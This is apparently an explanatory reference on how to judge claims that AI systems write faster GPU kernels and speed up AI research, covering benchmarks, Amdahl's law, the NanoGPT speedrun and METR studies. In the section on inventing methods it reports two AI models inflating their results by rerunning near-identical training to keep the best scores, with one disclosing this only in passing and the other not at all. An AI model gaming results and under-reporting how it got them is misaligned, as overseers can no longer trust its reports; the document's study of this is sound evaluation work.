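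Most of the papers do not report a dollar cost. Cursor ran 27 GPUs for three weeks, which is about 13,600 GPU-hours, or 58 for each of the 235 problems, not counting the cost of the language models. *FastKernels* used 6,900 agent-hours to evaluate its five agents, and one agent could need up to 2,500. KernelSeek's automatic rival has one of the few costs given in dollars, $660, but it produced a kernel that nobody would choose over FlashAttention-3.

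More computing can still improve the result. In another AVO test, eight agents worked for 32 hours on each of three tasks, using up to 256 GPU-hours per task. When the agents shared their kernels every four hours, the best kernel ran in 4% to 13% less time than the best from eight agents working alone. A company that runs one kernel on thousands of chips could easily save more GPU-hours than the search used, even from a small gain.

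### AI gains by headroom

The table starts with the baselines that left the least room for improvement. The order is approximate for the baselines lower down, because the main evidence that they left room is often the speedup itself.

| Expert baseline | AI system and chip | AI speed relative to baseline | Human guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLA and hand-written matrix multiplication | MaxKernel, TPU v6e | 1.00x | none |
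| cuBLAS matrix multiplication | Cursor, B200 | 0.86x overall, up to 1.09x on small matrices | none |
| FlashAttention-4, 80 cases | AVO, B200 | 1.03x on average | none |
| Fastest available attention kernel | KernelSeek, B200 and H200 | 1.07x and 1.10x on average | frequent |
| Hand-tuned mixture-of-experts training kernels | KernelPro, Hopper | 1.23x | none |
| Eight hand-tuned TPU kernels | MaxKernel, TPU v6e | 1.11x on average, 0.31x to 2.80x | none |
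| FlashInfer mixture-of-experts layer | Baidu's entry and AVO, B200 | 1.62x and 1.60x | frequent for Baidu, none for AVO |
| FlashInfer grouped-query attention | Cursor, B200 | 1.84x | none |
| Flash Linear Attention's Gated DeltaNet kernel | AVO, B300 | up to 4.1x | none |
| Three newer operations in the FlashInfer contest | Baidu's entry, B200 | 13.70x to 29.68x | frequent |

On dense attention, where the human record is most detailed, AI systems have roughly matched what experts achieve at the same stage of optimization. The AI systems' gains of 3% to 10% over the best existing kernels are close to TLX Attention's 7.3%. They are much smaller than the 1.5x to 3.0x speedups from FlashAttention-2 and FlashAttention-3, but those versions started from kernels that ran at less than half of the chip's peak rate.

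AI systems still trailed expert code on several important operations. They were slower than cuBLAS and expert code for ragged paged attention, and KernelSeek's H200 kernel reached only 0.67x the speed of expert code on 8-bit dense attention for processing prompts. AVO was faster than the FlashInfer reference on 60% of test inputs for one text-generation task, but on only 10.5% of test inputs for processing prompts with latent attention. Many of these tests used models from early or mid-2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stronger models have appeared since, so some of these losses may be out of date.

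The AI systems' gains of 1.6x to 1.8x over FlashInfer are larger than most yearly improvements in GPU software on unchanged chips, which are about 1.2x to 1.5x. But this comparison favors the AI systems, because the yearly figures cover whole workloads and the AI figures cover single kernels. FlashAttention-2's gain of up to 3.0x is a better comparison, and it is larger than the AI gains. AVO stands out more for how little time it took, needing one day for its mixture-of-experts kernel, while FlashAttention-2 came out 14 months after its predecessor.

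The contest speedups of 13x to 30x exceed the first FlashAttention's 7.6x over standard PyTorch, but the contest baselines ran at no more than 7% of the possible speed. Skilled engineers might have made similar gains by tuning those operations for the B200. The results are better evidence that AI can quickly tune code experts have not yet optimized than that it can improve on code they have finished optimizing.

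## How much of a kernel's speedup reaches the whole workload?

A company that runs AI models pays for the whole job, and any one kernel accounts for only part of the running time. The largest speedup in the FlashInfer contest was 29.68x, on sparse attention. A model that spent 1% of its time on that operation would run less than 1% faster with that speedup.

### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave the basic argument in 1967. Suppose a workload takes one unit of time, and one part of it takes a share s. If that part becomes σ times as fast, its time falls from s to s/σ, while the other 1 − s stays the same. The time saved is s − s/σ, or

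s(1 − 1/σ).

If a kernel takes a fraction s of a workload's runtime and becomes σ times faster, the speedup of the whole workload is 1/(1 − s + s/σ). The fraction of runtime saved is always less than s, because the kernel still takes s/σ of the original runtime, which stays above zero however large σ becomes.

A 1.235x speedup cuts a kernel's running time by 19%. This shortens the whole workload by 0.6% if the kernel originally took 3% of the workload's time, and by 7.6% if it took 40%. No speedup of the 3% kernel could save 7.6%, because it can't save more than the 3% it originally took.

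Doubling a kernel's speed saves half of its original running time, and doubling it again saves only another quarter. *AutoKernel* (2026) describes an agent that uses Amdahl's law to choose which kernel to work on. The agent moves to another kernel once it has doubled the current one's speed, reached 90% of the chip's peak, worked for two hours, or failed five times in a row.

### Twenty-two faster kernels

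The 1.235x figure comes from Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, who measured both the speedups of AI-written kernels and the share of running time that such kernels could affect. (They give 9% for the 40% example, which is about what you get by mistaking a 23.5% higher speed for 23.5% less time.)

GPT-5.6 and three smaller open models wrote kernels for 60 single-operation problems from KernelBench, and the kernels were tested on two A100 chips. Each kernel had to beat the fastest of three baselines: ordinary PyTorch, torch.compile, and stored torch.compile timings from the same hardware. All the tests used the BF16 number format, so the TF32 setting that inflated other KernelBench results did not inflate these.

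Agarwal and colleagues dropped four problems that had faulty correctness checks, which left 56. GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91% of them. Twenty-two kernels were verifiably faster than the baseline, with a median speedup of 1.235x and a maximum of 3.06x. One of the 22 multiplied triangular matrices and skipped the half of the output that is always zero. The best open model produced only three verified speedups.

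The faulty check accepted any answer within 0.01 of the correct one. One of the four problems applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers. The outputs in each row sum to 1, so they average about 0.0000025, and a kernel that returned only zeros would pass. One kernel scored 283x after writing only 0.3% of its output. Agarwal and colleagues investigated because that speedup was physically impossible. Another kernel applied softmax separately to blocks of 1,024 numbers, so each row summed to 384 instead of 1. It scored a believable 1.74x, and the researchers considered it their best result for two days.

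They then rechecked every claimed speedup. They measured errors relative to the size of the correct answer, checked how much of the output each kernel had written, tested known properties such as rows that sum to 1, and timed the kernels again. Three more speedups disappeared in the new timings.

### The addressable fraction

Agarwal and colleagues recorded where seven workloads spent their time to find out how much such kernels could matter. They counted three kinds of operation as already optimal: matrix multiplication in cuBLAS, FlashAttention, and convolutions in NVIDIA's cuDNN library. The addressable fraction is the share of time spent on operations that a new kernel could plausibly improve, such as normalization, sums and table lookups. Most of the remaining time goes to copying and rearranging data and, in training, to updating the model's parameters.

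| Workload | Already optimal | Addressable | Projected time saved, as published | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B transformer, inference | 85.9% | 8.9% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 14B transformer, training | 64.4% | 16.1% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 14B transformer, inference | 79.8% | 16.8% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| DLRM recommender, training | 32.5% | 41.9% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| ResNet-50 image classifier, inference | 36.8% | 46.1% | not given | 3.4% |
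| ResNet-50 image classifier, training | 29.0% | 55.3% | not given | 4.1% |
| DLRM recommender, inference | 37.4% | 58.2% | 8.6% | 8.6% |

The projections multiply the addressable fraction by the share of kernels that beat the baseline and by the fraction of time a typical successful kernel saves. For recommenders, the researchers wrote 12 new test problems, and AI-written kernels beat the baseline on five, with a median speedup of 1.552x. The largest speedup, 6.9x, came from one kernel that combined eight table lookups with the step that joins their results. For DLRM inference, the projected time saving is 58.2% × 5/12 × (1 − 1/1.552), or 8.6%.

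The published transformer projections also use these recommender results, although the paper describes the projections as based on results from the same domain. The last column uses the KernelBench results (22 wins in 56, median 1.235x) for the transformers and the image classifier. The transformers then save 0.7% to 1.3%, which agrees with the paper's summary of "roughly 1%".

The 8.6% is an average of two different outcomes. One table-lookup kernel takes 37.4% of DLRM's inference time. If an AI system makes that kernel 1.552x as fast, the total saving is about 16%, but if it fails, the total is about 3%.

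A stronger model than GPT-5.6 would probably win more often and by more, but the addressable fraction would still cap the saving. If every addressable operation in the 70B model took no time, the model would run only 1.10x as fast. This cap assumes that nobody can improve the "already optimal" kernels. Four cuBLAS kernels take 82.8% of the 70B model's time, so making them 1% faster would save 0.8%, more than the recalculated projection for all the addressable operations. AI systems have rarely improved on such kernels so far, and Cursor's kernel beat cuBLAS only on small matrices.

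The study is also limited to one type of chip, and to one batch size and input shape for each workload. Its KernelBench problems were all single operations, whereas engineers often gain more by merging several.

### The share changes with the workload

A kernel's share of the running time can vary widely within one model. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports training tests of a 2-trillion-parameter model on 512 GB300 chips. Attention took 3% of total GPU activity on texts of about 8,000 tokens and 64% on texts of a million. An attention kernel with a speedup of 1.10x would save about 0.3% of that activity on the short texts and 5.8% on the long ones. These figures only approximate the time saved, because the totals count activities that overlap.

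Overlap between calculation and data exchange can also reduce the benefit of a faster kernel. In large training runs, the chips exchange data while they calculate, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that the parts run one after another. If the calculation finishes sooner, the chips spend some of the saved time waiting for the exchange. In a test on 256 chips, the two main kinds of data exchange left the chips waiting for 8% and 5% of each training step, and a faster arithmetic kernel can't shorten those waits.

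Companies that serve language models have the same problem. In *A2Optimizer*, Lee, Jeun and colleagues (2026) point out that communication and CPU work limit how much any kernel can speed up serving, and that a kernel tuned for small batches may slow down large ones. They therefore judge each change by its effect on the whole serving system. When they measured 17 of the agents' changes this way on real chips, eight gained too little and three failed to run properly. A full test of one model took about 1.3 hours on eight H100 chips, so their system estimates the effect of most changes in a simulator and uses the chips mainly to check the changes it accepts.

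### Checking reported gains against the formula

When a report gives both a kernel's speedup, σ, and the gain for the whole workload, the formula gives the kernel's share of the original running time. It is the fraction of the workload's running time saved, divided by 1 − 1/σ.

*Kernel-Smith* (2026) reports two AI-written kernels that open-source projects accepted. One handles bookkeeping in SGLang, a program for serving language models. It was 4.78x as fast as the old code, but the median reduction in running time across 24 tests of the whole system was 0.5%, so the operation must have taken only about 0.7% of the total running time. Individual tests ranged from a 0.35% loss to a 1.75% gain, and at least part of that range is probably noise. The other kernel chooses experts in a mixture-of-experts model. It was 1.36x as fast as the old code and raised throughput by 1.85% to 3.00%, which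 implies that choosing experts had taken 7% to 11% of the running time.

Cursor's result doesn't fit the formula as well. Its attention kernel was 1.84x as fast as FlashInfer's, which saves 46% of the operation's time. Lin and colleagues write that the operation takes 2–5% of prompt processing time, depending on the serving configuration, so the kernel should save between 0.9% and 2.3% of that time. But when they installed it in SGLang, the time to first token improved by 3%, which would require the operation to take about 6.4% of prompt processing time.

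Rounding doesn't quite explain the difference, because even a 2.5% improvement would require a share of 5.3%. The 2–5% may instead be the operation's share after the new kernel was in place. In that case, the old kernel's share was larger, and the expected improvement is 1.7% to 4.2%, which includes the reported figure. The kernel may also have gained more than 1.84x on the inputs in this test. If the server was busy, each prompt that finished sooner would also have shortened the wait for the prompts behind it, which could explain the extra improvement. The gap could also be noise, since it is less than one percentage point and the SGLang tests in *Kernel-Smith* varied by more than that. Lin and colleagues report only one figure, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

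The kernel and workload speedups are easier to reconcile for AlphaEvolve's best-known result. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system sped up a matrix multiplication kernel by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If the kernel became 1.23x as fast, it must have originally taken 5.3% of the training time. In an interview in VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, one of the researchers describes the 23% as an improvement in running time. If that means 23% less time, the kernel became 1.30x as fast and must have taken 4.3% of the training time.

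Either share is plausible for one kernel among many, but Google has not published the actual share, so the formula can't confirm the result. The implied share is far below the 64% that matrix multiplication and attention took in Agarwal and colleagues' training test, so AlphaEvolve probably improved one of several matrix multiplication kernels that Gemini uses. The same 1.23x speedup on 64% of the training time would have cut total training time by 12%.

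| AI-written kernel | Kernel speedup | Reported gain for the whole workload | Share of time this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kernel-Smith*: bookkeeping in SGLang | 4.78x | 0.5% less time (median) | 0.7% |
| *Kernel-Smith*: choosing experts | 1.36x | 1.85% to 3.00% more throughput | 7% to 11% |
| Cursor: attention | 1.84x | first token 3% faster | 6.4% (stated: 2–5%) |
| AlphaEvolve: matrix multiplication | 1.23x or 1.30x | 1% less training time | 5.3% or 4.3% |

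### Whole models with many new kernels

Replacing many kernels at once affects more of the running time, but the overall speedup can still be small. In the FastKernels tests, kernels gained up to 6.6x on their own. Oliaro and colleagues also ran the agents' winning kernels inside complete models. After they removed kernels that crashed a model or badly corrupted its output, the models ran at 0.96x to 1.25x their original speed on average, depending on the agent.

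The gains were largest where the new kernels replaced most of the work. The object-detection model YOLOv10 ran up to 2.2x as fast, and the protein-structure model OpenFold3 up to 1.7x. Language models stayed within 6% of their production speed, consistent with the low addressable fractions Agarwal and colleagues found for transformers.

New kernels can also interfere with one another. An agent's version of one large section of YOLOv10 was 30.3x as fast as the production code when it used standard versions of the smaller kernels it relied on, but only 7.2x as fast when it used the agent's own versions. Across all the agents, 37% of the winning kernels for complete model layers gave wrong results when the smaller kernels were also AI-written.

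### What a saving of 1% is worth

The largest run in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* used 12,288 GPUs, so a 1% saving there would free the equivalent of 123 GPUs. In less than five days, that saving would equal the 13,600 GPU-hours that Cursor's agents used, not counting the cost of the language models. Google DeepMind reports that a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. That figure already covers the whole fleet, so it doesn't have to be adjusted for the share of time affected.

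However, a 1% saving is weak evidence of unusual engineering ability. GPU software on unchanged chips often improves by 1.2x to 1.5x a year, and at that pace a 1% saving takes 9 to 20 days.

Savings on separate parts of a workload also add up. If ten kernels each take 5% of the workload's time and each becomes 1.235x as fast, together they save 9.5% of the total. In *VibeServe* (2026), agents working on SGLang merged kernels in pairs, and each merger raised throughput by 6–7%. A second group wrote their own serving program for the same model and chip. They could merge all the kernels in a layer at once and change how the program handled requests. After about 25 hours, their program produced 1,375 tokens a second, compared with 815 for the modified SGLang.

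Other companies have made much larger gains with AlphaEvolve. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models, and that the software company Schrödinger made its models of forces between atoms about 4x as fast. Agarwal and colleagues project a gain of only about 1% for transformers, but Klarna's code was probably much less optimized than the code they profiled, and AlphaEvolve may have changed more than the kernels. Google DeepMind doesn't describe the baseline in either case.

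## When is faster code evidence that AI research is being automated?

People cite AI-found speedups as evidence for three different claims, and a speedup alone is not enough to establish any of them.

| Claim | Further evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| An AI system wrote fast code | correct output, a well-tuned baseline, and a record of what people achieve on similar code |
| It replaced skilled engineering hours | the time a skilled person would need to get the same speedup from the same starting code, less the time people spent directing the AI system and checking its work |
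| AI research as a whole is accelerating | signs that models are improving faster than before, for reasons other than more researchers or more chips |

The attention kernels from NVIDIA's AVO system are evidence that AI can write fast code. They don't show how many engineering hours AVO replaced, because AVO could read the source code of a kernel written by experts. Writing attention kernels is also a small part of AI research. Epoch AI, a research group, divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI systems automate each one.

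### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best record of human optimization work close to research comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. The contest began with the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. An entry must reach a loss of 3.28 on a collection of web text (a lower loss means the model predicts the next token better). Contestants change the model's design, its GPU kernels, and the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters during training).

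METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied the contest's history in *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (2026). It counted 77 records set by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup on the same hardware. That averages 4.6% per record and 6.6x a year, far more than compilers or GPU libraries usually gain.

The steps varied greatly in size. One early record gained 30% just by adopting FlexAttention, a new PyTorch tool for attention. Later gains were much smaller. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* attributes a 20% cut in 2025 to 14 pull requests, or an average of about 1.6% each.

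The same account separates training methods, such as a better schedule for batch sizes, from engineering, such as faster kernels. By its rough estimates, training methods saved 19 seconds and engineering saved 9. The boundary is not sharp. The account counts wider use of a 16-bit number format as a training method, but NVIDIA's engineers would probably call it software optimization.

METR also classified every record by where its main idea came from.

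| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or library | 6.7x | the FlashAttention-3 library |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0x | a pattern of connections between layers, borrowed from another kind of neural network |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6x | the Muon optimizer |

The three figures multiply to about 32x, which matches the 31x total apart from rounding. METR also judged how original each idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas, which range from changing a setting to making adaptations that need expert knowledge, produced about 21x of the speedup. Deeper ideas contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5x.

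But a speedup's size is a poor guide to its importance for research. Muon is one of the inventions that together gained only 1.6x, yet developers later used it to train the vastly larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Switching to FlexAttention gained 30%, but researchers learned little from it that FlexAttention's developers didn't already know.

### How well tuned was the starting code?

METR cites an estimate by Parker Whitfill that GPT-2 training has become 707x as fast on fixed hardware since 2019. If the speedrun accounts for 31x of that, the 45-minute program it started from was already about 22x as fast as the 2019 version.

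The starting program still left a lot of room for improvement, since contestants sped it up 6.7x by importing ideas from elsewhere. An AI agent that made the same program 6x as fast might therefore have done nothing new. But an agent that improved on the March 2026 record by 3% would have found something that 36 contributors had missed.

Newer models may also have seen the winning programs during training. Starting an agent from the latest record prevents it from copying later entries, but METR points out that the agent may still know relevant ideas from published papers.

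### AI agents in the speedrun

In June 2025, agents had trouble even reproducing improvements that people had already made. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned the contest's history into 19 tasks. In each task, the agent received one record's training program and had to reproduce the next improvement. Some versions included hints, ranging from pseudocode to a description like a research paper. The best reasoning models of the time struggled even with detailed hints.

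Four of the 77 records in METR's study, all from late 2025 or early 2026, are credited to an AI system alongside a person. Locus merged several steps of the loss calculation into one kernel, and Aster improved how a kernel reads memory. Hiverge improved how the chips share work and adjusted connections between layers. Station changed the training schedule and found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings for months.

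METR rated all four ideas as shallow or moderate, and none as invented. That is weak evidence that AI systems lack original ideas, because only a third of the records since January 2025 contain an invented one. Four of those records picked at random would have about a 20% chance of containing no invented ideas. METR doesn't know how closely people directed the systems, how much computing they used, or how many attempts failed.

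Wang (2026) reports another AI-found record from June 2026, when a system from the group Recursive_SI cut the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, or by 3.0%. That is nearly twice the average gain from the 14 changes in 2025, so it was a good result by human standards, but well within the range of contestants' earlier gains.

A related contest separates training methods from engineering by counting training steps instead of seconds. A faster kernel doesn't help, because it leaves the number of steps unchanged. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs in which 18 models worked on this task without human help. The baseline needed 3,290 steps and the best human entry needed 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%.

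Fable 5 also ran for 8.7 days, much longer than most of the others. After 24 hours it had closed 41% of the gap and Opus 5 had closed 36%, so much of Fable 5's final lead came after the first day. A ranking that ignores running time would partly measure how long each agent ran.

In another account of its speedrun experiments, Prime Intellect says the agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods but struggled to come up with new ideas. They needed new human records to keep improving. Claude Opus repeatedly stopped work, while OpenAI's Codex agent sometimes spent hours adjusting the same few settings.

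### Speedup tests at AI companies

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on capabilities and safety, with each major model. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 includes an internal set of research tasks, among them GPU kernels, language-model training and a new compiler. Recent cards also include outside tests by METR. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks, including the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of the contest.

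METR (2026) considered a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers. A main reason was the model's strong performance on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

Some tests try to convert a speedup into human working hours, but the conversion depends heavily on the starting code. An engineer might make an untuned Python script 4x as fast in an afternoon, while the speedrun's contributors, at their average pace, took nearly nine months to get the same speedup. Evaluators therefore can't apply one program's hours figure to another.

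METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measures human time directly. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the other group reached in eight. METR calls this a 1.8x speedup, but the figure compares human working times, and the script itself may have sped up by much more or less.

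Random assignment to the same task makes this study strong evidence about hours saved, although it was only a pilot. It compared two AI models with each other, so it doesn't measure how much time either would save someone who had been working without AI.

An agent can save far fewer hours than an engineer would need to do the task alone. If an agent does a job that would take an engineer eight hours, but the engineer spends two hours directing it and three checking the result, the agent saves three hours. In a January post on the limits of its task-length measure, METR (2026) says that calculating research speedup requires records of the time people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves. It adds that a better model may need half as many human interventions but fail in more complex ways, so each intervention takes longer.

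Companies also report figures for whole research teams. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's token output per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6, which its researchers use for many tasks, including optimizing training systems. But token counts measure how much text and code the models produce, and are weak evidence of how useful it was.

Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge 8x as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents make individual researchers more than 2x as productive. The second number is much lower partly because people write more code when it is easier to write, including code they would not have thought worth the effort before.

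Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a productivity gain of 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that it is unclear what this means. One reading is that Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if, in exchange, every technical employee could do four hours of work in one. The post says that this reading, if it were true, would be a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner.

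Google DeepMind's best-known figures are savings in production, such as the 1% cut in Gemini's training time from AlphaEvolve's kernel. These savings are good evidence that the code was useful, but they don't show how long an engineer would have taken to write it.

### Inventing methods and choosing experiments

Making code faster suits AI agents unusually well because the goal is clear and a test can score each attempt within minutes. Researchers also have to think of new methods and decide which experiments are worth running. Two studies from October 2026 tested those abilities separately.

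In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI agents could match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention the agents had not seen. In SDPO, a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At similar running times, it achieved only 15%. The method seems to have come from earlier work that the model had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

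Both models also inflated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which is the same error as reporting the luckiest timing of many equally fast kernels. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention its own reruns at all. The researchers therefore had to check everything themselves, and the time they spent checking counts against any hours the agents saved.

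Carrying out a known idea was also difficult. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method, but it still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several poor results.

The comparison sets a high standard for the agents, because SDPO is a published success and many human research projects produce nothing comparable. A typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might also have failed to match SDPO. The study covers only one invention, so the percentages could be quite different for another.

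AI systems did much better at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended research tasks. The model proposed experiments and interpreted results, while a fixed coding agent did the programming, so skill at writing code could not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of H100 time. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used their best attempt on each task as the baseline.

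The multiplier measures how much less experimental computing a researcher needs to match the expert's score, so matching it with half as much gives 2x. Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3x, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. With only eight tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15x to 4.37x.

TasteVal also shows how much a rate of progress can depend on the unit of measurement. The best models' computing multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, or 16x a year. Their final scores doubled only every 14.6 months, or about 1.8x a year, with no sign of acceleration. The rates probably differ because extra experiments eventually add little to an expert's score, so an expert could need much more computing to match a slightly higher score.

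The two studies are compatible. TasteVal gave the models a fixed problem and a small budget, and compared them with a few experts under test conditions. Owen and Bye asked for a new method as good as one that came out of a complete research project. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the two models Owen and Bye tested first. An AI system could be better than experts at deciding what to try next on a given problem and still rarely produce an important new method.

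### Why algorithmic progress is a different rate

Developers need less computing each year to train a model of a given ability, because they find better designs, training methods and data. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimate this gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. Its similarity to the NanoGPT speedrun's 6.6x a year is a coincidence.

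Algorithmic efficiency usually concerns how much arithmetic training requires, while a code speedup concerns how long training takes. A new kernel that does the same arithmetic in half the time makes training faster without reducing the number of operations. An optimizer that reaches the same loss in half as many steps does reduce the arithmetic.

Even for a single model, GPT-2, the estimated gain depends on what is measured. METR cites analyses by Whitfill and Hans Gundlach, both of which find that the arithmetic needed to match the original model has fallen by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Whitfill also finds a 707x speedup in running time since 2019, or about 2.5x a year. Running time has fallen faster because changes such as 16-bit numbers and FlashAttention help a chip do its arithmetic sooner. Gundlach estimates a total gain of only about 75x, measured as a reduction in cost.

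Model size also matters. METR cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the largest efficiency gains come from innovations that help more as models grow, such as the Transformer. The speedrun uses a tiny model, so it can miss such gains, and some tricks that save a second there may be useless at larger scales.

Hardware also limits how much faster code can get, but nobody has found a comparable limit for training methods, which can keep reducing the arithmetic that a task requires.

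Even a correct estimate of sixfold progress would not show that AI is doing the research, because people could produce a steady sixfold gain every year without AI's help. A rise in that rate would indicate acceleration, but an evaluator would still have to find out what caused it.

### Evidence of faster research

In a July post, METR (2026) explains that individual contributions such as AlphaEvolve's kernels and the AI-assisted speedrun records are hard to generalize from because evaluators can't easily compare them with human effort and people mostly report the successes. Trends in model capabilities avoid both problems, but they reflect human research and additional computing power as well as AI's contribution. They also lag, because an improvement is visible only once a better model exists.

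METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure such a trend inside a company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff examined internal data for eleven weeks and conducted about fifteen interviews. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

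Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would be responsible for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

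Anthropic's own estimate was slightly lower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report in August described a considerable acceleration from AI, but less than 2x. Anthropic was less certain in a confidential version, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of that version's indicators. In a separate review of the report (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

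These results mostly concern well-specified tasks. Epoch AI also found faster progress on three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in those fields are easy to check automatically, which makes it easier to train models on them. Code optimization has the same advantage, so AI systems may improve at it sooner than at the parts of research where attempts take longer to score.

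## Which baselines and tests should an evaluator apply to a claim?

The procedure below is this reference's own proposal, not an established standard.

1. Name the reference class: the kind of software, how well tuned the starting code was, and how old the hardware and its software are.
2. Build the strongest available baseline. Run every library, compiler and setting that a competent team could have used, and keep the fastest correct result for each input.
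3. Check the new code on hidden inputs, then time it and the baseline again on the same machine.
4. Convert a kernel's speedup to an end-to-end gain, using the kernel's share of the running time in a real workload.
5. Compare that gain with what people achieved in the same class over the same length of time.
6. Count every target that the AI system attempted, scoring failures and slowdowns as 1x.
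7. Compare the human hours, computing time and money that each side spent.

Steps 2 and 3 require only the code and a suitable machine, and they can remove most of a claimed speedup. Steps 6 and 7 require records that usually only the developer has. Without those records, an evaluator can confirm that the code is fast but can't tell how reliably or cheaply the system produces such code.

### The starting code and its strongest rival

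The same work can look excellent or poor depending on the baseline. In *KernelShift* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026), coding agents tuned 79 kernels for an Arm server processor, starting from plain C++ code that a compiler had already optimized. Each kernel also had an expert version from one of four software libraries. The table shows the best agent's average for each library. The comparisons to compiled code were calculated from the published scores.

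| Library | Experts, over compiled code | Best agent, over compiled code | Best agent, over experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMD Loops (general examples) | 2.1x | 3.3x | 1.56x |
| ncnn (computer vision) | 4.4x | 12x | 2.74x |
| llama.cpp (language models) | 7.9x | 16x | 1.95x |
| KleidiAI (Arm's hand-tuned kernels) | 28x | 20x | 0.70x |

The best agent's largest speedup over compiled code was 20x, on KleidiAI, the only library where it lost to the experts. A developer who reported only the 20x would be accurate but omit that Arm's engineers had reached 28x. The KleidiAI result covers only six kernels, and the agent won on two of them.

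Even a careful comparison can leave out a strong baseline. In *JustGoal*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked a general coding agent to write kernels with a speedup of at least 1.2x over existing B200 kernels. The agent got no kernel documentation, profiling instructions or ready-made tests. The researchers checked every kernel themselves and timed them all in one environment, emptying the chip's cache before each run. The agent's kernels achieved speedups of 1.14x to 2.34x over the fastest open-source library on 8 of 10 operations. They were slower on FlashAttention-4's forward pass (0.77x) and about equal on one other operation (0.99x).

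These results are good evidence of autonomy, but the baseline included only FlashAttention-4 and FlashInfer, not NVIDIA's cuDNN. Adding cuDNN to a similar comparison cut KernelSeek's average gain on the B200 from 1.39x to 1.07x. The agent also wrote a separate kernel for each input size, while a library has to support all sizes.

An evaluator should also ask who wrote the baseline. Lin and colleagues created the SOL-ExecBench baselines by running several AI agents on each problem in rounds. Agents in later rounds could build on earlier solutions, and the fastest valid program became the baseline. The agents could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages, so a CUDA kernel might beat the baseline easily and still be slower than an expert's CUDA code.

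### Rare errors and second measurements

Many correctness tests use too few random inputs. FlashInfer-Bench, the benchmark behind the MLSys contest, tries three per workload by default. Shui and colleagues submitted a token-selection kernel with a reported speedup of 18.05x, then found that it could give wrong answers in rare cases that a short test might miss. They now recommend many more trials as a final check on suspicious or important cases.

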